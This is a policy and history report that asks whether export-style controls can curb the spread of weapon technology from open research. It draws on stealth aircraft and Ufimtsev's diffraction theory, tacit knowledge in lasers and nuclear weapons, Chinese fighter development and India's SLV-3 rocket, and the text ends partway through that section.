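# Open science and the spread of weapon technology: can export-style safeguards cover nanotechnology and AI research?

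## The question and the terms it depends on

The engineers who designed the first American stealth aircraft in the 1970s, planes that radar can barely detect, drew on a theory that a Soviet physicist had published openly, as the historian Peter Westwick recounted in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021). Knowledge crosses borders through papers, conferences, joint laboratories and study abroad, and some of it helps people build weapons, often ones the original researchers never had in mind. Governments have tried to slow this spread mainly by requiring people to get a licence before they send certain goods or technical information abroad. Governments and their critics now disagree over how far licensing can cover research in artificial intelligence (AI) and in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre.

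That disagreement is partly about how much open collaboration adds to other countries' arsenals, and partly about whether anyone could write and enforce a workable rule. Several terms in the debate have more than one current meaning, so they need to be defined first.

### Open science and dual use

In this report, open science means research whose authors publish the results and whose participants may work across borders without government permission. Many people use the phrase more narrowly, to mean free access to papers and data. A paper behind a journal's paywall still counts as open here, because a foreign laboratory can buy it.

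A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military uses, but official definitions vary. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares several. The European Commission and the US government both define dual use by an item's applications, which must include military ones as well as civil or commercial ones. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, focused instead on the people using the technology, who might work for human betterment or for bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also counted research that could cause harm by accident.

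Even the plain civil-and-military definition of dual use covers a lot. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, a 2025 essay by Håvard Rustad Markussen in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who let four Iranian doctoral candidates work in a laboratory with a scanning electron microscope. Such microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s and are standard equipment in materials science, but Norwegian law classes them as dual use because a researcher can use one to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich material for nuclear weapons. Police arrested the professor in December 2019, and a district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison before a higher court overturned the conviction.

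Markussen concludes that the label "dual use" has become close to arbitrary and would like to retire it. Even if the label is worth keeping, an official can learn very little from it about whether to worry if it covers both microscopes and centrifuges. The official also needs to know how much the item would contribute to a particular weapon in a particular user's hands.

### Conventional weapons and mass-damage potential

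A conventional weapon is one that is not nuclear, chemical or biological. The United Nations' *Conventional arms and the arms trade* notes that the category is easier to define by what it excludes, then lists examples such as tanks, combat aircraft, warships, artillery, small arms and landmines. Missiles are hard to classify because the same missile can often carry an ordinary explosive or a nuclear warhead. Their technology is also hard to classify as civilian or military. According to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinate their missile exports, the technology in a rocket that launches satellites is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile.

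Mass-damage potential is the capacity to cause harm on the scale of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever a technology's legal category. The term is useful because legal category is a poor guide to how much harm a technology can do. No treaty outlaws cyber weapons, for example. In *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of the same 2016 volume, Harris noted that they threaten lives only indirectly, through routes that include attacks on nuclear and chemical plants, gas pipelines and water supplies.

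The stealth aircraft is a case of open research feeding a conventional weapon, whereas people who want controls on AI or nanotechnology are often worried about something that could cause mass damage. Evidence that published physics helped to shape an aircraft does not show whether published computer science would help anyone to kill a million people. The two cases also differ in how much leakage a government can tolerate. A rival that gets a better aircraft two years early is a familiar military problem, and a rule that merely delays the rival may be good enough. Delay helps much less if a single success by a single group could be catastrophic.

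### Export controls and safeguards

An export control is a law that requires a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical information to a foreign country or person. The items appear on a published control list, whose entries usually include technical thresholds. Many countries add a catch-all control, which also requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told by the government, that the buyer intends a forbidden use.

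Four groups of governments coordinate these laws. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, 42 states control exports of conventional arms and of dual-use goods such as electronics, sensors and lasers. Seven industrial countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members and concentrates on rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, sets conditions for nuclear exports. It began after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group does similar work on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, according to its 2025 statement.

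None of the four rests on a treaty, and none issues licences. The members agree on lists and guidelines, which each government then applies, or fails to apply, under its own law. Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group all decide by consensus, so one member can block a change. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reported that a Russian veto had kept several items off the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the European Union had responded by adopting those controls themselves. Membership is also uneven. China takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group but does not belong to Wassenaar or the MTCR.

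Safeguards, in the strict sense, are a different instrument. They are applied by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, by its own account out of a wish to use nuclear energy peacefully while protecting against its misuse. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes technical measures by which the agency independently checks that a country is not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful purposes. These measures include on-site inspection, material accounting, surveillance, environmental sampling and seals that reveal tampering (US Department of Energy, 2021).

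Export control limits the transfer of technology, whereas safeguards allow the transfer but require inspections of how the technology is used. If a country wants to buy a research reactor under export control, officials in the selling country decide whether it may leave, and their control mostly ends once they approve the export. Under safeguards, the buyer receives and runs the reactor, and inspectors keep returning to account for the fuel.

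An exporting country can refuse a licence without the buyer's consent, but safeguards inspectors can enter a country only if it has agreed to let them in. This is why the IAEA (2015) emphasises that safeguards rest on legally binding agreements. Most of these agreements come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

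Nuclear trade combines export licensing with safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a Trigger List of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and exporting any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. In other fields, licensing mostly operates without safeguards. The MTCR has no verification provisions. Harris compared nuclear, biological and information technology and found international oversight of civilian activity only in the nuclear case.

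The phrase "export-style safeguards" is therefore a little misleading. It means licensing and similar limits on transfer, without inspections of the recipients. The IAEA's system works quite differently, so its record gives little reason to expect export-style safeguards to succeed for AI or nanotechnology.

### The argument that openness spreads weapons

People often assert that open collaboration spreads weapon technology as though it were a single observation. It is better to treat it as an argument with four premises:

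1. Published work contains knowledge that is relevant to weapons.
2. Joint work passes on skills that authors leave out of their papers.
3. Recipients can turn this knowledge and these skills into weapons, and do.
4. The recipients would not have obtained them as soon by other means.

If all four hold, openness speeds up the spread of weapons. (Whether a government should then restrict it is a further matter, since restriction has costs of its own.)

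Hardly anyone denies the first premise outright. The second concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from experienced colleagues and never fully write down. Westwick's example is nuclear physics. Many of the American scientists who built the atomic bomb had trained at European universities, Soviet nuclear scientists had benefited from the same ones, and China later had Soviet advisers.

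The third premise requires both ability and intention, and it fails more often than the first two. Key concepts for the x-ray laser, a centrepiece of President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s, came from a Soviet conference that a physicist from the Livermore weapons laboratory had attended. Weapons-relevant knowledge therefore crossed the border during the Cold War, but the United States never fielded an x-ray laser weapon.

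People skip the fourth premise most often because it concerns what would have happened if the knowledge had not been shared. An investigator can check the other premises against evidence such as the paper, the laboratory's record of the visitor, and the weapon ten years later. Tracing a weapon back to a foreign publication can make the case feel complete, but it establishes only the route the knowledge took. The recipient might have had other routes, such as its own research, espionage, or a purchase from a less careful supplier.

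Suppose a state with access to foreign laboratories needs eight years to build a certain radar. If it would have needed nine years without that access, collaboration contributed one year, and if it would have needed twenty, collaboration contributed twelve. The radar's designers could cite the same foreign papers in both cases, so citations alone cannot establish how much collaboration contributed.

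Real cases vary in this way. Scientists in many countries saw in 1939 that a nuclear weapon was possible, so closing any one journal then would have done little to keep the basic idea secret. In the case of stealth, American agencies had funded research on radar scattering since the 1950s, and it is unclear how long their own theorists would have needed without the Soviet paper. The Norwegian appeal court noted that knowledge of how to use the microscope was already public, which implies that the fourth premise was false for the Iranian visitors.

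Defenders of openness also need to support their premise. When they argue that "they would have got it anyway", they are making a claim about what would have happened if the research had not been shared openly. Nobody observed that outcome, so their claim needs evidence as much as the opposing one does.

### Four views

Those who favour restricting collaboration argue that no one can tell in advance which paper or visiting student will matter, and that it is prudent to decline partnerships with states that channel civilian science to their armed forces. Some institutions have already imposed such restrictions. Markussen reports in Issues in Science and Technology that the Norwegian research centre NORCE stopped hiring from China, Iran and Russia on security grounds, and that several Danish universities cut ties with Chinese and Iranian ones.

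Defenders of openness reply that such measures drive away good researchers and slow science, yet keep little from a determined state, which could find most of it in a library or buy it from a catalogue. Markussen wants officials to ask first whether the knowledge is already public and whether the research is basic. At present, these two tests serve mainly as exemptions that a defendant can invoke.

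A third group, mostly people who study how engineers build weapons, thinks that know-how is the real barrier and that both sides overrate written information. Westwick observes that the design principles of nuclear weapons are now well known, but that the difficulty of manufacturing the weapons has still kept many countries from acquiring them.

Proponents of international limits think that one country's restrictions mostly move the work elsewhere, and that states therefore need to agree on what none of them will develop. They can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons altogether. Harris credits both treaties with giving the norm against such weapons its legal force.

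These positions are less opposed than their holders sometimes think. Someone convinced that know-how is the barrier to building weapons has equally good reason to leave journals unrestricted and to scrutinize joint laboratories, where researchers share know-how.

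## What a published paper can pass on, and what it cannot

Stealth aircraft are a good test of how much people can learn from a text without contact with its author. When American engineers designed their first stealth aircraft, they used a theory by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which they read in a translation of his book. He had not by then trained them, visited their companies or shared a laboratory with them.

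### From a Moscow publisher to an American aircraft

Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, where he studied diffraction, the way waves bend and scatter around the edges of an object. His papers began to appear in 1957, and his book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, came out in 1962. By a widely repeated account, Soviet officials allowed publication because they saw no significant military or economic value in the work. But a colleague pointed out in the book's foreword that some of the results were of interest for radar.

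The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book in 1971 and cleared the translation for unlimited public release. According to Hankins's review of Westwick's history of stealth, *#BookReview*, engineers at the aircraft company Northrop had asked for the translation. But the reader who became famous for using it worked for Northrop's rival, Lockheed.

That reader was Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the division from 1975, recalled in a memoir that Overholser came to him one April afternoon with the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth, found deep inside a long and dense Russian paper. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) transcribes the passage. Rich misremembered some details. The "paper" was a book of more than 200 pages, and he dated it to nine years before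 the conversation, but by then the Russian edition was thirteen years old and the translation four.

Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) recounts that Overholser had realised a computer could predict an aircraft's radar echo before anyone built the aircraft. The resulting program, Echo 1, treated an aircraft as a collection of flat panels, calculated the echo from each and added the results. Lockheed's designers chose flat facets over smooth curves because Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, according to *Stealth*, a short history by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that started the stealth programme.

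DARPA had not invited Lockheed to its design contest, because it did not know about the company's earlier secret work on aircraft with small radar echoes, but it let Lockheed join on a one-dollar contract. Lockheed and Northrop then built large models for testing on a radar range, and Lockheed won the contest. Its test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in 1977, and its F-117 attack aircraft first flew in 1981. Northrop later built an experimental surveillance aircraft, Tacit Blue, and then the B-2 bomber, both with curved surfaces.

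### The gap that Ufimtsev filled

When a radar wave strikes metal, it drives electric currents in the surface, and those currents radiate the echo. Anyone who knew the current at every point could calculate the echo. Physicists could solve for the current exactly on a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinitely long cylinder. An aircraft's shape was far too complicated, so they had to approximate.

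The usual approximation, physical optics, treats each patch of metal that the wave reaches as if it belonged to an infinite flat sheet. On such a sheet the current has a simple formula:

j⁰ = (c/2π) n × H₀

Here j⁰ is the current density, c is the speed of light, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and H₀ is the magnetic field of the incoming wave. The factor c/2π comes from an older system of units. On the shadowed side of the body, physical optics sets the current to zero.

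This works well in the middle of a broad panel but badly near its edge, where the metal no longer resembles an endless sheet. Ufimtsev therefore wrote the true current as a sum, j = j⁰ + j¹, and set out to find how much the extra term j¹ adds to the echo. Usually j¹ is comparable to j⁰ only within about a wavelength of an edge, bend or point, so on a large body it matters over only a small part of the surface.

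Ufimtsev never wrote down j¹, which generally can't be expressed in familiar functions, but found its effect by subtraction. Mathematicians already had an exact solution for a wave striking an infinitely long wedge. Subtracting the physical-optics answer for the same wedge from that solution leaves the edge's contribution. A short stretch of a real edge is much like the edge of a wedge, so the same remainder can be used there too. For a cylinder of finite length, Ufimtsev treated the curved side, the flat ends and the rims separately and added the results. He then corrected for waves that leave one edge and scatter again at another, and compared his predictions with exact theory and with measurements.

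Stealth designers needed this correction more than most engineers did. Tilting a flat panel sends the main reflection away from the radar, and much of what still returns comes from the edges, where physical optics is least reliable.

American universities had their own approach to edges, developed by the mathematician Joseph Keller, which traced waves as rays. Simple ray tracing breaks down in some directions. It predicts an infinitely strong field wherever neighbouring rays meet, and a sudden jump in the field at the boundary of a shadow. Kenneth Mitzner, who worked on the B-2 at Northrop, explained in the foreword to Ufimtsev's *Fundamentals of the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (2014) that stealth designers often care about those directions. He recalled that engineers at both companies called Ufimtsev's version "industrial-strength" diffraction theory, because the theory the universities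 then favoured could not yet handle their problems.

### Why small errors mattered so much

An object's radar cross-section, written σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar. A radar's energy spreads out on the way to the target, so it weakens with the square of the distance R. The echo spreads out and weakens by the same factor on the way back, which makes the returning power proportional to σ/R⁴. Because a radar needs some minimum power to detect a target, the greatest distance at which it can do so is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

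The fourth root is very unkind to designers. Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary aircraft at 300 kilometres:

| Cross-section, compared with the ordinary aircraft | Detection range |
|---|---|
| The same | 300 km |
| One half | 252 km |
| One tenth | 169 km |
| One hundredth | 95 km |
| One thousandth | 53 km |
| One ten-thousandth | 30 km |

DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut the range of Soviet radars tenfold. Westwick explains that this required cutting an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000 while keeping the aircraft about the same size.

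A target that severe changes which errors an engineer can tolerate. If the edges of an ordinary aircraft supplied 1 percent of its radar echo, its designers could ignore them. But if the whole echo has to fall to 0.01 percent of its original value, those edges alone return a hundred times the total allowed. A theory that treated edges more accurately would have been a refinement in most branches of radar engineering, but calculations for this target could be useless without it.

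### How much of the aircraft came from the book

Rich's Rosetta Stone story has become the popular account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117* repeats it and adds that until the 1970s, efforts to reduce radar echoes had been limited to absorbent materials and internal structure.

William Bahret, who led much of that effort for the US Air Force, remembered it differently. His *The Beginnings of Stealth Technology* (1993) describes a programme that began measuring aircraft echoes in the early 1950s. In the late 1950s the team covered a whole jet in absorbent material and flew it against radars for 18 months. By the mid-1960s they had concluded that shape was the most important first step, and they designed an unmanned aircraft to prove it, with the engine on top, hidden from radars below. Companies were shaping aircraft too. According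 to Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth*, Convair started preliminary design of its triangular Kingfish in 1957, and Boeing was testing and reshaping its Quiet Bird in front of radars when Ufimtsev's book first appeared.

What these teams lacked was a good way to calculate. Bahret recalled that in the early days the available methods could barely predict the echo of a football shape. The team worked by what Bahret called cut-and-try: they built a model, measured it, added detail, and measured it again until more detail stopped making a difference. (They once put a model transport aircraft with spinning propellers on the test stand. They had reduced its weight much more than its thrust, and it flew off the stand.)

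Ufimtsev's theory therefore reached people who had spent twenty years learning by experiment which shapes worked, and it let them test designs on a computer before building anything. Sandboxx suggests that the theory made stealth economically feasible, which is more believable than Rich's claim.

Westwick's history describes other contributions to stealth aircraft. Engineers used computers first to calculate echoes and then to fly the aircraft, since stealthy shapes are often unstable and need corrections faster than a pilot can make them. The Air Force had built test ranges sensitive enough to measure very small echoes, and Northrop had employed a group of radar physicists since the early 1960s. Workers at both companies had to form panels to unprecedented tolerances and apply absorbent coatings whose properties changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Both companies put designers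 and production staff in the same building, so that a machinist could tell a designer directly that a part was impossible to make.

Westwick also thinks the theory made a stronger impression at Northrop than at Lockheed. This fits Mitzner's recollection of singing "Go, Ufimtsev" with a colleague to the tune of a college football song. But a reader in the online forum thread *question on northrops 1960 70s rf lo work* reports that, according to Rebecca Grant's book on the B-2, Northrop designed its entry for the first contest without Ufimtsev's work, relying on long experience of measuring real aircraft. That report is second-hand, and according to Hankins's summary of Westwick, both companies used the theory. The two accounts are still compatible if Northrop took the theory seriously only after losing to Lockheed.

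It would be useful to know whether only one team had the theory. If so, the contest would come close to an experiment, in which the team without the theory still reached the final. It would be a messy experiment, though, because Westwick attributes Northrop's defeat to a different cause, a compromise that left aerodynamics specialists with more say over the shape than they had at Lockheed.

Without the book, the Americans could still have tried other methods. Ufimtsev noted in 1962 that other researchers had published on similar problems at about the same time, mostly using different methods, and Keller's approach was improving too. The Soviets also had access to American work, and Ufimtsev was reading unclassified American papers on scattering. A Soviet ban on publication would probably have delayed the Americans and raised their costs, but it is much less likely that it would have stopped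 them from building the aircraft, given what they could already do.

### Why the Soviet Union did not build it first

Soviet designers could read the book in their own language nine years before it was translated into English. If access to the theory had mattered most, they should have been first. Soviet analysts had also learned of the American project from the American trade press by 1975, so ignorance of it does not explain the Soviet delay. Westwick even credits Soviet strategists with recognizing before the Americans did how much stealth would change warfare.

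Part of the explanation is probably that the Soviet Union had less use for such an aircraft than the United States, which needed a new way past Soviet air defences. Rich counted fifteen different missile systems defending Soviet cities and vital interests, compared with two American systems. In 1973 Israel, flying advanced American jets, lost 109 aircraft in 18 days, mostly to radar-guided missiles and anti-aircraft guns that the Soviet Union had supplied to Egypt and Syria.

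The other part is industrial. Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's Skunk Works, used to say that the Soviets could not have copied the company's SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. Johnson was boasting about his own company's product, and his claim was too broad, since the Soviet Union launched a submarine with a titanium hull in 1968. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a country able to weld thick plates for a submarine may still lack the skills to make thin, precise aircraft panels, just as a country with a theory of diffraction may lack the computers to apply it to a whole aircraft.

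Russia did not fly a stealth combat aircraft until 2010, 48 years after Ufimtsev's book appeared in Moscow. The Soviet Union collapsed in between, so the gap is a poor measure of how long a determined Soviet programme would have needed, but it does show that access to the theory was not the main obstacle.

### Tacit knowledge, and the laser that nobody could build from papers

The skills of Lockheed's machinists and Bahret's model-makers are tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. In a laboratory, some tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, such as the feel for whether a weld is sound. Other tacit knowledge would fit in one sentence, but nobody writes it down because nobody has noticed that it matters.

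(Tacit knowledge should not be confused with written secrets. The published versions of Ufimtsev's theory concentrate on perfectly reflecting bodies, whereas stealth aircraft carry absorbent coatings. According to Mitzner, engineers have extended the theory to other surfaces, but much of that work is classified or proprietary. A foreign reader lacks it because someone locked it up, and a spy could supply it in an afternoon.)

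The best-known study of tacit knowledge in physics is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and produces powerful infrared pulses. A Canadian defence laboratory developed and announced it in 1970, and other laboratories tried to build their own. The device looked simple, its makers had published descriptions, and the people trying to copy it were competent laser physicists. Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that had tried to build one and traced where each laboratory had got its information.

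None of the laboratories built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. A go-between who knew the design but had never built the device was no help. In some cases even long acquaintance with a successful builder was not enough.

One of the missing details was the length of the electrical lead between the capacitor and the electrodes. The laser needs a very fast discharge, and a long lead slows it down. Builders who had closely copied a working machine kept the lead short, in some cases without knowing why. Circuit diagrams do not show wire length, so someone working from one could connect the right parts in the right order and still get no laser light.

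Collins's study is limited to one device, a small number of laboratories and the technology's first few years, and the groups that made the most visits may also have been the keenest. Companies soon began selling TEA lasers, and a physicist who could buy one no longer needed to know about the lead. A technology that few people have the skills to build at first often becomes a product that anyone with the money can order.

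### The same argument about nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who stressed the importance of judgement. Computer programs only approximate what happens in an explosion, so designers have to decide whether a result is believable and whether a change to a proven design is small enough to be safe. New designers learned to do this by working beside older ones and by comparing their predictions with the results of real tests.

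MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that if written information were enough, later nuclear powers should have developed the bomb much faster than the first. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own until August 1949. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped designing and testing, and retired without training successors, the world would lose part of its ability to make nuclear weapons even though the documents survived. The world would in that sense "uninvent" them, although rebuilding the ability would be easier than creating it had been.

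The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bomb also needs plutonium, and the Soviet Union first had to find uranium and build reactors. A lack of material can slow a programme even when its designers know exactly what to do. There is also evidence on the other side. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design for a plutonium weapon that the laboratory judged credible.

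The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The young physicists only had to produce a design on paper, not cast plutonium or machine explosives. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied were mostly concerned with refined weapons for a modern arsenal, where small margins matter. A group satisfied with a crude device would need less of their judgement. This is a concern for any technology that could cause mass damage, because even a crude version may do serious harm.

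### Have advanced weapons become harder to copy?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that latecomers can no longer copy a technology cheaply after the leader has paid for the research and the mistakes, though this was roughly possible in 1900. Scholars of international politics had long assumed that latecomers still had this advantage. Westwick cites the paper to support the observation that other countries have struggled to reproduce stealth.

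Their reason is complexity. A modern fighter has far more parts than its predecessors, and each has to work with all the others in extreme conditions. By their figures, the F-4 fighter of the late 1950s had about a thousand lines of software, and the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, had 1.7 million. More interactions create more problems that engineers discover only by building and testing. The solutions are spread across thousands of people and many firms, and no single document contains them. So a country that steals the blueprints or takes apart a captured aircraft learns what the leading country decided, but very little about why.

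Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers' attempts to match a rival's weapon. Before the First World War, Germany set out to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had an equivalent in service within three years of the Dreadnought's entry into service in December 1906. China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, went much more slowly, despite extensive espionage and a far more connected world economy. DARPA dates the first flight of the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, to 2011 and its entry into service to 2018. Gilli and Gilli doubted that it was the F-22's equal. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines, an especially clear sign of trouble.

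The blades of a jet engine's turbine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their own alloy. They survive because air flows through tiny channels inside them and because the manufacturer grows each blade as a single crystal. Textbooks explain both principles, but firms take decades, and many scrapped castings, to learn how to produce thousands of such blades with few defects.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal later in 2019, and Gilli and Gilli answered them. The dispute was largely about how widely the argument applies and what should count as catching up. Copying the F-22 is close to the hardest possible test. A country may fail it and still gain a great deal from a good missile, a cheap drone, or an aircraft that is somewhat worse than the F-22 but much more numerous. Basing a general rule on two cases is also a problem. Battleships and stealth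 fighters differ in complexity, but the countries differ too. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas China started from far behind.

### What China has done since

Events since 2019 have weakened the claim in Gilli and Gilli's title that China has not caught up yet. At an air show in 2021, China displayed J-20s with Chinese engines. Outside estimates put the number of J-20s at around 300 by 2025, compared with the fewer than 200 F-22s that the United States built. In December 2024, people in China filmed two new tailless combat aircraft in flight. In September 2025, the Chinese navy released footage of a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier using an electromagnetic catapult, which only the United States had previously used at sea.

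In May 2025 Reuters reported that American officials believed a Chinese-made J-10 flown by Pakistan had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-built Rafale. The J-10 is an older design without the stealth of the J-20, so this supports the critics' point that a country does not need an F-22 to threaten a modern air force. But one engagement is weak evidence of the aircraft's quality, because the result also depends on missiles, radar aircraft, tactics and luck.

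Engines remain the best evidence for Gilli and Gilli's argument. The WS-15, the more powerful engine that China intended for the J-20, was still in flight tests in 2023, twelve years after the aircraft first flew. Outsiders can count aircraft in photographs but cannot see how many hours an engine runs between overhauls or how large an aircraft's radar cross-section is. The public evidence therefore does not settle whether Chinese fighters now equal American ones.

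*Two Decades of Stealth* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) observed that no other nation seemed close to deploying anything like the F-117. Lockheed's aircraft had entered service in 1983, according to Sandboxx, and China's first stealth fighter came 35 years later. Ufimtsev's theory was in print in English for all of that time. The know-how barrier was therefore real and lasted for decades, but it gave way once a rich and determined state had trained the engineers, built the factories and produced several generations of aircraft. Gilli and Gilli explained convincingly why copying is slow, but gave much less reason to think that a country that keeps practising will stay behind.

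### Which readers gain

Ufimtsev's book was useless to a country without computers, radar ranges or an aircraft industry, and of limited use to the Soviet Union, which had an aircraft industry but less need for this kind of aircraft. It helped two American companies that were already working on the problem and lacked a method for one part of it. Lockheed needed a calculation, which can be written down. The physicists Collins studied in British laboratories were also experts with good equipment, but the papers on the TEA laser were not enough for them because those papers left out practical details that no one had thought to print.

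Publication mostly helps readers who already have the industry and skills to use it. This is reassuring about poor states and small groups, at least where a weapon is hard to manufacture, but less so about a government's strongest rivals, who are best able to turn a paper into a weapon.

But those same rivals are also the most likely to have managed without the paper. A state with enough radar physicists to exploit Ufimtsev's theory has enough to work on an alternative. A paper usually saves such a state time, and how much depends on how close its own researchers were. As a rival becomes more capable, it therefore becomes easier to show that a paper was useful to it but harder to show that the paper was necessary, which complicates the case for keeping papers from capable rivals.

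All of this depends on the technology being hard to make. Westwick notes that some newer technologies, such as AI and cheap drones, depend less on precision manufacturing than stealth did. If the product is software, a publication that includes the working code gives readers much more than a theory, and they don't have to master a manufacturing step such as welding titanium.

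## How civilian cooperation has fed weapons programmes

Civilian cooperation between states brings engineers together, whereas the Lockheed engineers who used Ufimtsev's book had never worked with him. Engineers from one country train at another's test sites, handle its equipment and question colleagues who have already made the expensive mistakes, so they can pick up tacit knowledge that papers leave out. India's rocket programme is a good case for studying how much of this knowledge ends up in weapons, because historians can compare American diplomatic files with Indian project reports and the engineers' own recollections.

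### From Thumba to a satellite launcher

On 21 November 1963 a small American rocket took off from Thumba, a fishing village near India's southern tip, and released sodium vapour high in the atmosphere. It was a sounding rocket, which carries instruments up for a few minutes and falls back without reaching orbit. Thumba lies close to the magnetic equator, where physicists wanted to measure high-altitude winds and electric currents. Siddiqi (2016), in *Another global history of science*, describes how Vikram Sarabhai, the physicist who founded the programme, used this location to attract foreign partners and their equipment. NASA donated rockets and lent much of the other equipment, France's space agency provided the sodium experiment, and the Soviet Union later gave a helicopter and a computer.

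NASA also trained the launch crew. According to Maharaj (2011), in *Space for Development*, a history of space relations between India and the United States, the first eight trainees spent about six months at NASA centres. They learned to assemble imported rockets, launch them safely, track them and collect the data, but not to design or manufacture one. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who trained at three NASA centres in this period, later ran the project that built India's first satellite launcher, and after that the country's missile programme. (In 2002 he became president of India.)

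Some American officials hoped that space research would keep India away from nuclear weapons. After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, Jerome Wiesner, the dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that space was the only realistic substitute, and Siddiqi reports that the State Department explicitly agreed. But in February 1965 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, asked NASA about a satellite launcher. The obvious model was the Scout, a four-stage, solid-fuel rocket that NASA flew from Wallops Island in Virginia. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, replied that India could in principle buy Scouts for scientific research, but that the State Department would have to decide on any transfer of the technology. The department never approved a transfer.

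Earlier that month Frutkin had estimated for the State Department that India could probably build a launcher in eight to ten years with French and Japanese help, or in seven or eight with American help. On those figures, full American assistance would have saved a year or two. This was one official's guess, and it was too optimistic, since India took fifteen years. Still, estimates from the time of what a country could have done without a particular supplier are rare, and this one puts the value of American help quite low.

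India went ahead with other partners. The French company Sud Aviation licensed India to build a sounding rocket called the Centaure, and the work taught Indian engineers how to make propellant and steel casings. The first rocket of their own, launched in 1967, was 7.5 centimetres wide and weighed about 10 kilograms. They then built progressively larger rockets, up to the SLV-3, a 17-tonne satellite launcher.

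American officials refused many of India's requests, and Maharaj describes what followed in several cases. Munitions rules restricted exports of a chemical that binds solid fuel together, so the engineers at Thumba made their own. An American company could not get permission to sell India a 16-tonne vibration table for testing, and a British company sold one instead. The head of the guidance team recalled that the Americans would not even provide catalogues of their gyroscopes. The French firm Sagem supplied the inertial measurement unit, which senses a rocket's motion, for the first flights. The refusals probably delayed the project, but they did not stop it, because other Western countries were willing to sell.

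The first SLV-3 failed in August 1979. The second put a 35-kilogram satellite into orbit in July 1980.

### Was the SLV-3 a copy of the Scout?

The best-known account of the SLV-3's origins comes from Gary Milhollin, founder of the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks exports useful for nuclear weapons and missiles. *India's Missiles*, his 1989 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the SLV-3's design "virtually identical" to the Scout's. Both rockets were 23 metres long, had four similar solid-fuel stages, and lifted about 40 kilograms into a low orbit. Both also used "open loop" guidance, which can keep a rocket pointing the right way but cannot correct it if it drifts off course. Milhollin wrote that NASA had sent India unclassified technical reports on the Scout.

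The Wisconsin Project later made a stronger version of this claim. Its presentation *The Link Between Space Launch and Missile Technology*, given after India's 1998 nuclear tests, states that Indian engineers saw the Scout's blueprints at Wallops Island and that the SLV-3 was "an exact copy" of the Scout.

Maharaj objects that those who say NASA handed over blueprints have produced no document to prove it. He concedes that nobody can be certain, but thinks, based on declassified files and his interviews, that Indian engineers more likely worked from freely available reports and their own experience with sounding rockets. The hardware also differed, since the Scout's makers cast its first stage as a single motor, whereas India's engineers built theirs in segments, using a French type of steel they had first come across in the Centaure.

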